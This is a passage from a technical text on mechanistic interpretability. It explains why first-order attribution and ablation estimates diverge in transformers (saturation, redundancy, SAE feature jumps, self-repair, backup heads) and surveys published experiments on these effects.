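The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At an input of 6, its output is 0.998 and its slope is 0.0025, so the attribution is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Setting the input to 0 lowers the output to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, which is more than thirty times the attribution.

Using the slope at an input of 0 instead overestimates the change. The slope there is 0.25, so the linear estimate is that increasing the input to 6 raises the output by 1.5, even though a sigmoid can never exceed 1. In attribution patching, the estimate can therefore differ a hundredfold depending on which prompt supplies the gradient.

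Attention weights saturate in the same way. If $s_j$ is a head's score for position $j$, the softmax gives position $k$ the weight

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \sigma\Big(s_k - \log \sum_{j \neq k} e^{s_j}\Big).$$

Kramár and colleagues point out that changing a single key changes only one attention score, so the weight on that position is a sigmoid of its score.

In the Aunt Sally example of the previous section, the aunt's-name feature supplied a score of 2, and removing it lowered the logit by 1.90. Its first-order attribution is 1.05, which is too low but closer than the 0 it gets when we hold attention fixed. If the feature supplied a score of 6 instead, removing it would lower the logit by 2.49, but its attribution would be only 0.07. First-order attribution gives almost no credit to the features that make a head attend to a position once the head attends there firmly.

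Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B. They gave the model a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and replaced activations with those from a version about Beijing. They ranked every query, key, value and head output by estimated and by measured effect. Many queries and keys had large measured effects but low estimates. Patching many of these also changed an attention weight substantially, as we would expect if saturation were the cause. Most of them moved up the ranking when the researchers recomputed the softmax exactly, a correction covered in a later section.

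Neurons have flat regions too, because GELU is close to zero for all strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by attributing to a neuron's output instead of its input. A real intervention has the same effect either way, but the rest of the network responds more linearly to the output than to the input.

The output measure can also saturate. When a model is almost certain of a token, the token's log probability is close to zero and can hardly rise further, whereas a logit difference has no such ceiling. Kramár and colleagues used log probability and note that a logit difference might have made the first-order estimates look better.

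### Thresholds

Suppose a ReLU neuron computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1.5)$, with $a = b = 1$. Its output is 0.5 and its slope with respect to each input is 1, so each input's attribution (slope times value) is 1. Ablating either input by setting it to 0 brings the sum below the threshold of 1.5, so the output drops by only 0.5, half the attribution.

The slope is correct only for the first half of the change, until the sum reaches the threshold. The attributions add up to 2 and the ablation effects to 1, but the output is only 0.5.

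A neuron like this works as an AND gate, and Anthropic describes a possible example in a model that plays the board game Othello. Researchers had trained SAEs on the model and traced how it computes that the square c-3 now belongs to the player. In one example, the feature for this fact was an AND of three others: the current move on b-4, the player's own piece on d-2 and an opponent's piece on c-2. Needing several inputs makes sense because a player captures pieces in Othello by enclosing them between two of their own, and c-3 lies between b-4 and d-2. However, these SAEs had about 60 to 100 active features for a 128-dimensional stream. According to Anthropic, features from such dense dictionaries tend to have mixed meanings when they are weakly active, so the three inputs may not match their labels exactly.

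### Redundancy

Now suppose the output is $\min(1,\, a + b)$, again with $a = b = 1$. The sum is 2 and the function is flat above 1, so the slope and both attributions are 0. Removing either input alone also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

Here the first-order estimate of each ablation is exact, so ablating one input at a time would confirm the attributions, and we would conclude that neither input matters.

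Redundancy of this kind occurs inside attention heads. If two positions hold the same information and a head attends to both, lowering the score of one shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and show why the gradient misses it. If $g_k$ is the slope of the logit with respect to the attention weight $\alpha_k$, then the slope with respect to the score $s_j$ is

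$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = \alpha_j \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

Raising one attention score takes weight from the other positions, so the effect on the logit depends on how the positions' contributions per unit of weight differ. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute equally per unit, the slope of the logit with respect to each score is nearly zero, even though the head as a whole may have a large effect.

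Suppose an attention head gives three positions weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and they contribute 1, 1 and 0 to the logit per unit of weight. The head adds 0.9 to the logit, but the logit's slope with respect to the first position's attention score is only 0.45 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.045. If we block attention to the first position, the second position's weight rises to 0.82 and the logit falls by only 0.08. Blocking the first two positions lowers it by the full 0.9.

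Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several open-weight models. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal slopes $g_k$. Every input had some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The counts depend on the chosen cutoffs and don't measure how much of a model's behaviour relies on redundant attention.

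Whether a zero attribution is an error depends on the question. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from Judea Pearl in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier would not have saved the prisoner, but that doesn't make both of them innocent. Changing one attention score alone has almost no effect, so a zero attribution is about right for that question. To predict what happens when we remove an earlier feature that raises both scores, however, we need their joint effect. It is hard to know in advance which scores an early feature will change.

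### Joint requirement

If the output is the product $a \cdot b$, with $a = b = 1$, each input has an attribution of 1. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each attribution matches the effect of ablating that input. But the attributions sum to 2, twice the output, because each input gets full credit for it.

Transformers contain many such products. An attention score is a query times a key, a head's output is an attention weight times a value, and many recent models multiply two vectors inside each MLP layer. Holding attention weights fixed avoids double counting in a head's output by giving all the credit to the value and none to the weight.

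Double counting also affects a single feature if it feeds both sides of a product. Edin and colleagues give an example in which an upstream quantity of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make the query and by 5 to make the key, so the score is 12 × 15 = 180. The slope of the score with respect to the upstream quantity is 120, so the attribution is 3 × 120 = 360, although removing the quantity lowers the score by only 180. Halving the attribution would fix this example but would be wrong for a component that feeds only the query, whose attribution is already correct. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that real components can contribute unequally to the two sides.

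The table compares the three functions of two inputs.

| Function, with $a = b = 1$ | Output | Attribution of each input | Drop when one is removed | Drop when both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,\, a + b - 1.5)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\min(1,\, a + b)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a \cdot b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the joint drop differs from the sum of the single drops. The joint drop minus that sum is the interaction between the inputs, which is positive for redundant inputs and negative for inputs that the output requires together. Correcting the estimates one input at a time can't recover this interaction. Zhang and Wang note that the second-order expansion of a joint change has an extra term for every pair of components, and that the number of steps needed to compute all these terms grows with the square of the number of components.

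Starting with both inputs at 0 and restoring one of them gives different results. With $\min(1,\, a + b)$, the slope at zero is 1, and restoring either input brings back the whole output. With the other two functions, the slope is 0 and restoring one input does nothing. So we can find parts that are required together by removing them from an intact run, and redundant parts by restoring them to a corrupted run.

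*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses this asymmetry to sort the connections between a model's components. It assigns a connection to an AND gate if it matters only when broken in an intact run, to an OR gate if it matters only when restored to a corrupted run, and to an adder if it matters in both cases. Breaking one AND connection changed the model's output distribution about as much as breaking two, as in the first and third rows of the table. Breaking one OR connection had little effect, partly because of how the study defined OR connections. The sorting also depends on the circuits found by breaking and by restoring connections being similar in size. If the first is much larger, some additive connections are mislabeled as AND.

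### Cancellation

A feature usually affects the logit through many paths, and the gradient sums their positive and negative effects. Suppose the direct path raises the logit by 10 and the paths through later layers lower it by 9, so that removing the feature lowers the logit by 1. If the first-order estimate overestimates the indirect reduction by 10%, giving 9.9 instead of 9, the estimated total effect is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

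Kramár and colleagues tested whether cancellation explains missed neurons in practice by comparing direct and total effects in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. They examined the three most serious false negatives that they could correct by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. For two of these neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, while the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10% in the indirect effect is enough to make the estimate zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

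This failure depends heavily on the prompt, and averaging over many prompt pairs made it less of a problem. But averaging can cause a second kind of cancellation, when a component raises the logit on some prompts and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates, which loses the sign of the effect.

Cancellation can also make one part of a state look more important than the whole. Suppose two runs of a model differ by (2, −3) in some state, and the gradient of the output with respect to that state is (2, 1). To first order, copying the whole state from one run to the other changes the output by 4 − 3 = 1, while copying only the first coordinate changes it by 4.

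Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that to first order the effects of perpendicular parts sum to the effect of the whole state, so one part's effect can exceed the whole state's only if the remaining parts have the opposite effect. They found large excesses in methods that search for the direction with the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the entire final state from a negative film review to a positive one had the same effect on the choice between "terrible" and "great" as replacing the whole review, while copying a single trained direction had three times that effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching the effect of replacing the input.

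The same caution applies to very large shares, like that of the opening-bracket feature in the previous section, which contributed 314% of another feature's activation.

### Features that enter and leave

The nonlinear steps so far are part of the model. An attribution graph that connects one SAE's features to another's adds one of its own, because the second SAE's encoder sets most features to zero.

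In a TopK SAE, the encoder gives every feature a score, keeps the $k$ largest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. Their activations are 5, 3 and 0. If an intervention in an earlier layer lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second, and the activations become 5, 0 and 2.9. A change of 0.2 in one score has changed two activations by about 3 each. A standard attribution graph includes only features that were active before the intervention, so it predicts 5, 2.8 and 0.

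In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often this happens in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two consecutive layers of a small Pythia model. The Pythia-70M SAEs keep 16 of 32,768 features at each position. Li removed each active feature in the earlier layer, one at a time, at 512 positions in ordinary text.

Removing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Even reducing a feature's activation by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When a removal changed the selection, the features that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. For the median feature that entered or left, the activation changed 6 to 10 times as much as the score.

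A ReLU SAE has no such jumps, because it keeps every positive score and a feature that has just become active starts near zero. In a public pair of ReLU SAEs, removing a feature made at least one other feature cross zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The ReLU and TopK SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the jumps follow mathematically from the TopK rule. In the transcoders of the previous section, whether a feature is active doesn't depend on its rank among the others, but it still jumps from zero to its threshold when it becomes active. Li did not test features of this type.

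### Selecting again

Li's alternative is the margin graph, named after a feature's margin, the distance its score must move before the feature enters or leaves the selection. Write $p$ for the scores before the intervention and $\widehat{\Delta p}$ for their predicted changes. The margin graph predicts the new activations as

$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(p + \widehat{\Delta p}\big).$$

The margin graph uses the same first-order estimates of change as the standard graph, but applies them to all features, active or not, and then selects again.

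Li measured the error as the length of the difference between predicted and true activations, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting no change scores 1. For the SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the median error after removing a feature was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph. On the other four TopK pairs, it was between 0.77 and 0.80 for the standard graph and between 0.03 and 0.13 for the margin graph. For the ReLU pair, the standard graph's error was only 0.075.

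Most of the improvement comes from selecting again rather than from including more features. Li tested a version that includes every feature but applies the old cutoff to each one. Its median error, pooled over removals and weaker interventions, was 0.516, close to the standard graph's 0.564 and far above the margin graph's 0.033. The margin graph's remaining error comes from curvature in the model itself. The graph would be exact if the block between the two SAEs were linear along the change. Averaging the gradient over five points before selecting again reduced the error to 0.00003.

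The size of an intervention's effect on each feature is not enough to predict which inactive features will become active. A feature strongly connected to the removed one may be too far below the cutoff to become active, while another may become active with little change in its own score because a competing feature's score fell. When Li supplied the true number of newly active features, the margin graph's ranking identified 85% of them. Choosing the features closest to the cutoff identified 43%, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase identified 3%.

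The advantage shrinks when several features are removed together. With all 16 active features of the Pythia-70M SAE removed, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the standard graph's 0.631. The margin graph also doesn't save time on single interventions. On a data-centre GPU, 48 exact recomputations took 2.9 milliseconds, while the margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds. Li recommends recomputing if we only need the new activations.

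Features just below the cutoff also make graphs from different SAEs look less alike than they are. Li trained SAEs on the same layers from different random starting points and rewrote one SAE's graph in terms of another's features. On a scale where 1 is a perfect reconstruction, the result scored 0.85 using all of the second SAE's features but 0.47 using only its active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, compared with 11% for a random 10%.

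### Better feature predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the more accurate activations also predict the model's output better. The prompts were phrases such as "The author near the cabinets", where the next verb should agree with "author", not "cabinets". Li measured the output as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

For each intervention on a layer 3 feature, Li inserted the predicted layer 4 activations into the original run and let the later layers recompute. The SAE's error stayed at its value from before the intervention. Li compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change the intervention itself caused. The table gives the average gap over 4,893 interventions, excluding those whose true effect was below 0.034 logits.

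| Feature activations inserted at layer 4 | Mean absolute error, in logits |
|---|---|
| Standard graph's prediction | 0.146 |
| Standard graph's prediction plus random new features | 0.185 |
| Activations from before the intervention | 0.237 |
| True activations after the intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph's prediction | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice the standard graph's and larger than the error from predicting no change. Predictions made from the true activations were also worse than predicting no change, so inaccurate activations can't be the main cause.

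The cause is that the SAE's error is held fixed. The residual stream equals the SAE's reconstruction plus this error. In the example with three features, suppose the second and third have perpendicular directions of length 1. Replacing the second with the third moves the reconstruction by about 4.2. If the stream itself moved by only 0.2, the error must have changed by almost as much as the reconstruction, in the opposite direction.

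The imbalance is smaller in real SAEs but still substantial. On the five TopK pairs, the features that entered or left moved the reconstruction a median of 1.25 to 1.72 times as far as the stream moved. In the intact model, the change in the SAE's error cancels the excess. Li's test keeps the old error, so the excess reaches the later layers. The standard graph leaves out both the jumps and the matching change in the error, and these two omissions partly offset each other.

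The output test covers one pair of SAEs and one task. Li planned a second task, repeating a sequence, but dropped it because Pythia-70M favoured the right token on only 44% of the trial prompts. We therefore don't know how much the fixed error matters in larger models or for other behaviours, though the attribution graphs in the previous section also keep their error terms fixed.

The same mechanism makes it risky to pass predictions through a chain of SAEs. Li predicted the change in the middle layer's features, decoded it, and used the result to predict the next layer's features. The errors were 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph, hardly better than predicting no change. The error fell to 0.053 when Li carried the first-order change through both blocks in the residual stream and applied an encoder only at the last layer.

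## Case studies of erasure, self-repair and the choice of ablation

A component's direct share of the logit can differ from its ablation effect even when we compute both correctly, because later parts of the network respond to the component. Studies of single mechanisms show what this response is and whether it already occurs in the ordinary run or only after the ablation.

### Heads that erase another head's output

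Elhage and colleagues suspected that some components delete what earlier layers wrote, to free up space in the residual stream. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023), Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream. A later component reads an earlier component's output and writes its negative, which they call erasure.

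To track an output through the model, they used the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2},$$

where $b$ is the component's output and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left along its direction. If $a$ is another component's output, a negative ratio means that it points the opposite way.

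On 300 samples of training text, one head in the first layer stood out. The ratio for its output stayed at about 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of the first-layer head's output.

Two components can point in opposite directions without one responding to the other. To test for a response, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads and changed nothing else. The ratio after the third layer's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on that head's output.

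Direct logit attribution tends to give the writer and the erasers contributions of opposite sign. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions to the logit difference between the model's top two predictions, at every position in 30 samples. The correlation was −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so the erasers' contribution fell by about 0.6 for each logit attributed to the writer. These figures count only the part of the erasers' output that depends on the writer. With their whole output, the correlation is only about −0.16, presumably because these heads also have other functions.

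The writer's share therefore overstates its net contribution. If its share is 3, the erasing heads remove about 1.8 on average, leaving 1.2. Tracing the writer's output through later layers with attention weights fixed would capture most of this erasure, because the erasing heads receive that output through their value vectors, and that path is linear.

To show how misleading the direct share can be, Janiak and colleagues picked tokens whose readout directions align with the first-layer head's output and built prompts that call for them. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and the head has a large share of this difference. Its share hardly changed when they replaced its input with 300 unrelated passages, though the same replacement strongly affected the shares of the four other heads with the largest contributions.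 The first-layer head's large share is therefore not evidence that it helps determine where the object is.

This test can't distinguish erasure from a nearly constant output, which would give the same result even if no later head erased it. Janiak and colleagues recommend comparing prompts with different correct answers, which cancels constant shares, and also using activation patching.

Some larger models also have layers that partly cancel the previous layer's output. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open-weight models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. For two outputs of equal length, −0.2 means the second layer removes a fifth of the first layer's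 output, far less than in the GELU-4L case.

Individual directions differ widely from the average. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues used each layer's Jacobian to measure how the layer responds to the strongest parts of the previous layer's output. Layers reversed some directions almost completely and amplified others by about half. Linear attribution would still give a feature along a reversed direction its full direct share of the logit, even though the next layer would cancel nearly all of the feature's contribution.

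They also scaled the earlier layer's output up and down in the next layer's input, and the opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, switched to writing in the direction of the missing output, as if replacing it.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reported the first known case of a network replacing a missing output. The paper traced how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like the one about John and Mary, a task known as indirect object identification. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, but ablating all three at once lowered the logit difference between the names by only 5%.

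After the ablation, other heads began to contribute directly to predicting the correct name. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the strongest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Each of the other four copied both names, copied the wrong name, or tracked the subject of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation was caused by dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model trained without dropout. They replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows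 new heads when it loses one. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less after the ablation.

Compensation for an ablated layer was measured on 1,209 factual prompts as the sum of the changes in all later layers' direct effects. When a middle layer was ablated, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. At some depths, the ablated layer's direct effect predicted the compensation well. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit explained 92% of the variance.

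### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (counting from 0), one of the heads that respond when the name movers are missing. This head's function is well understood. When earlier layers predict a token that already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

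The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

On the name prompts, the head lowers the logit for "Mary" because the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are removed, the head suppresses "Mary" less, so the logit falls by less than the name movers' direct contribution to it. This head and a similar one in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers were removed.

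When the name movers copy a name, suppressing heads attend to it more, while backup heads attend to it less. To find out what backup heads detect, McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output along the readout direction for "Mary". Most backup heads hardly reacted, so they must respond mainly to other parts of the output, which direct logit attribution ignores.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removes ten heads that retrieve information from the text in Pythia-410M, one after another, and tracks both responses. The backup response grew, and suppression fell almost to zero by the tenth removal. Releasing suppression can therefore offset a loss only up to the amount that the suppressing heads were originally subtracting.

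Ablating a head is not enough to determine which response occurred. In this example, the head contributes 3 to the logit, everything else contributes 2, and one later component responds.

| Later component | Its output with the head | Its output without the head | Logit with the head | Logit without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | −2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Backup | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

In both rows, the head's direct share is 3 and ablating it lowers the logit by 1. In one, the suppressor cancels most of the head's output in the intact run, and the apparent self-repair occurs because this erasure stops when the head is ablated. In the other, the backup has no effect until the head is ablated.

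### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Name prompts and factual prompts are narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair of single attention heads on general training text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 disappears and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

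One study examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, and some heads showed no clear relation between direct effect and ablation effect.

Some of this repair happens without any later head or neuron. Pythia models run attention and MLP layers in parallel, so only normalisation comes after the last layer's heads, but these heads still showed self-repair. Several components often push towards the same token, so removing one shortens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then scales up the others' contributions, as in the earlier two-feature example. Anthropic notes that this part of self-repair may be a by-product of LayerNorm rather than something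 that training selected for.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30% on the tokens with the highest direct effect. They sometimes describe this as 30% of the self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect. It also limits each token's value to between 0% and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. A result of 30% could mean that normalisation makes up for 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it makes up for all of it or more on three tokens in ten and for none on the rest. They acknowledge this ambiguity and treat the figure as a rough indication.

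Some self-repair also comes from neurons that stop erasing a head's output when the head is ablated. In one experiment on Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

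### Compensation that was there before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their view, the compensating components counteract a signal all the time, and ablation only reveals this by removing the signal.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. For each statement, they paired a true and a false version and set these core neurons to a series of values, described by a number $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their actual values, at −1 they have their values from the opposite statement, and at 0 they are halfway between. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict closely followed a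 straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values in between well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A unit that switched on only when the signal was lost would not follow a line, because its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, which means that the unit counteracts the core neurons.

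Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the units are not a random sample. The responses follow the line only between −1 and 1 and level off beyond that. But the team found the same pattern on the name prompts, where seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, who measured the logit of a single token. Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, which usually changes less than a single logit when the normalisation scale changes.

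Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that backups can be undetectable in the intact model. They prove that a dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. To find backups, they measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again with the name movers ablated, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model alone.

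The two results are compatible. Suppose a backup's contribution is $2 - 2\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal. At $\lambda = 1$ the backup contributes nothing, so ablating it has no effect and it looks irrelevant. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 2. Its response to the signal is linear, but we can see it only by changing the signal. First-order attribution would assign the backup zero and correctly include its response in the name movers' attribution. It would miss that response only if the backup stayed inactive until the signal fell below some threshold.

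### Zero, average and resampled replacement

Ablation, like first-order attribution, needs a replacement value, and each choice has its own drawback. A component's ablation effect depends on this choice, although we have so far compared direct shares with ablation effects as if each component had only one.

| Replacement | What would happen if the component... | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | wrote nothing | Later layers may depend on its usual output |
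| Average over a set of prompts | wrote its average output | Keeps any information common to those prompts |
| Output from another prompt | wrote what it writes on that prompt | Adds information from that prompt |

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on a component's average output as a constant. Setting an output to zero can also change the normalisation scale more than average ablation or resampling does. Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one last-layer head in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect. The scale fell on 100% of them with zero ablation, 99% with average ablation and 91% with resampling. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive.

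The result of average ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same sentence structure but three different names. If they had averaged over the original prompts, the replacement would have kept the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs to solve the task. The average may also be an output that the component never produces. If a head copies "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, its average output promotes both names at half strength.

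A resampled output is at least one that the component actually produces, but results depend on which prompt it comes from. McGrath and colleagues therefore used 15 replacement prompts, and their results still varied widely between prompts.

The scale used by Ahmad and colleagues makes these differences concrete. If a neuron's value is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its opposite, setting it to $v$ corresponds to

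$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

If a neuron has a value of 1 on a true statement and −1 on a false one, setting it to zero gives $\lambda = 0$, which removes only the difference between the statements. If the values are 6 and 4, setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda = -5$, far beyond the false statement's $\lambda = -1$. Setting it to its average, 5, would give $\lambda = 0$. The values differ by 2 in both cases, so the neuron carries the same information, but zero ablation is a much more drastic intervention in the second.

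Zero and average ablation can single out different heads. An SAE feature in layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B responds to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. The table shows how the feature's activation changes when each of four heads in that layer is ablated separately, on 2,000 prompts with a repeated token.

| Head | Set to zero | Set to its average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
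| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. With average ablation, head 2 has the largest effect, which is to lower the feature's activation. This is one feature in one layer, so it doesn't show how often the methods disagree.

One explanation is that setting head 3 to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. But average ablation also has a problem, because the average comes from the same prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3's output indicates that a token has appeared before, its average output still carries that information, so average ablation can't remove it. An average over prompts without repetition would be a better test.

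Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of such unusual internal states. They suggest freezing the normalisation scale, replacing an output only along selected paths, or avoiding zero ablation. But unusual states can't easily explain all of it. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation even when they kept the core neurons between two values that those neurons take on real statements, although these values may still have been unusual in combination with the rest of the network's activations.

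### Removing components together

Ablating components one at a time misses redundancy even with a suitable replacement, as the toy calculations in the previous section showed. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

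Redundancy also makes it hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues found that 26 heads, including the backups, were enough to produce 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference on the name prompts. They then removed the same heads from this circuit and from the full model and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when they searched for sets that would widen the gap, they found some that left the two up to 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The full model apparently still used parts that the circuit left out.

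The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of components, so nobody can test them all. The method of Gong and colleagues needs only two ablations per candidate, but the researcher must first choose which components to remove. When they started with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the known backups ranked no higher than expected by chance.

### Two readings of a small ablation effect

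Suppose a component has a large direct share, but ablating it barely changes the output. Rushing and Nanda ask whether to call such a component irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The suppressor and backup example suggests the answer depends on what the later components were doing before the ablation.

"Irrelevant" is closer to the truth in the suppressor case. The head wrote 3 logits, but the suppressor cancelled 2 of them in the intact run, so the head's net contribution was 1. In the backup case, the head contributed 3 of the 5 logits, and nothing cancelled them. The model could do without the head, but those 3 logits still came from it. Disabling the head lowers the logit by 1 in both cases, so the distinction doesn't matter if we only want to predict that effect.

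We can tell the cases apart by checking the direct shares of later components in the intact run and how they change after the ablation. We can also hold later components at their original outputs. When Gong and colleagues did this to the heads their method had selected, ablating the name movers sharply reduced the logit difference. The selected heads had been doing much of the repair, which supports the second reading for the name movers. But the first reading is also partly right, since 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured came from heads that had been suppressing the answer.

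Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem if we only want a list of important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair makes their measured effects too small. This reasoning fails when the repair is nearly complete. A search by ablation effect could easily have overlooked the name movers, because removing all three reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues found them by measuring direct effects on the logits. But in GELU-4L, the same approach would have picked out a head whose output later heads mostly erase.

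## Experiments that compare feature attributions with interventions

Ablating every feature in a large SAE takes too long, but researchers can check attributions by ablating only the features active on one prompt or the top-ranked ones. Some experiments compare the sign or size of each ablation's effect with the attribution estimate. Others only test whether the features with high attributions matter.

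### The Kobe Bryant prompt

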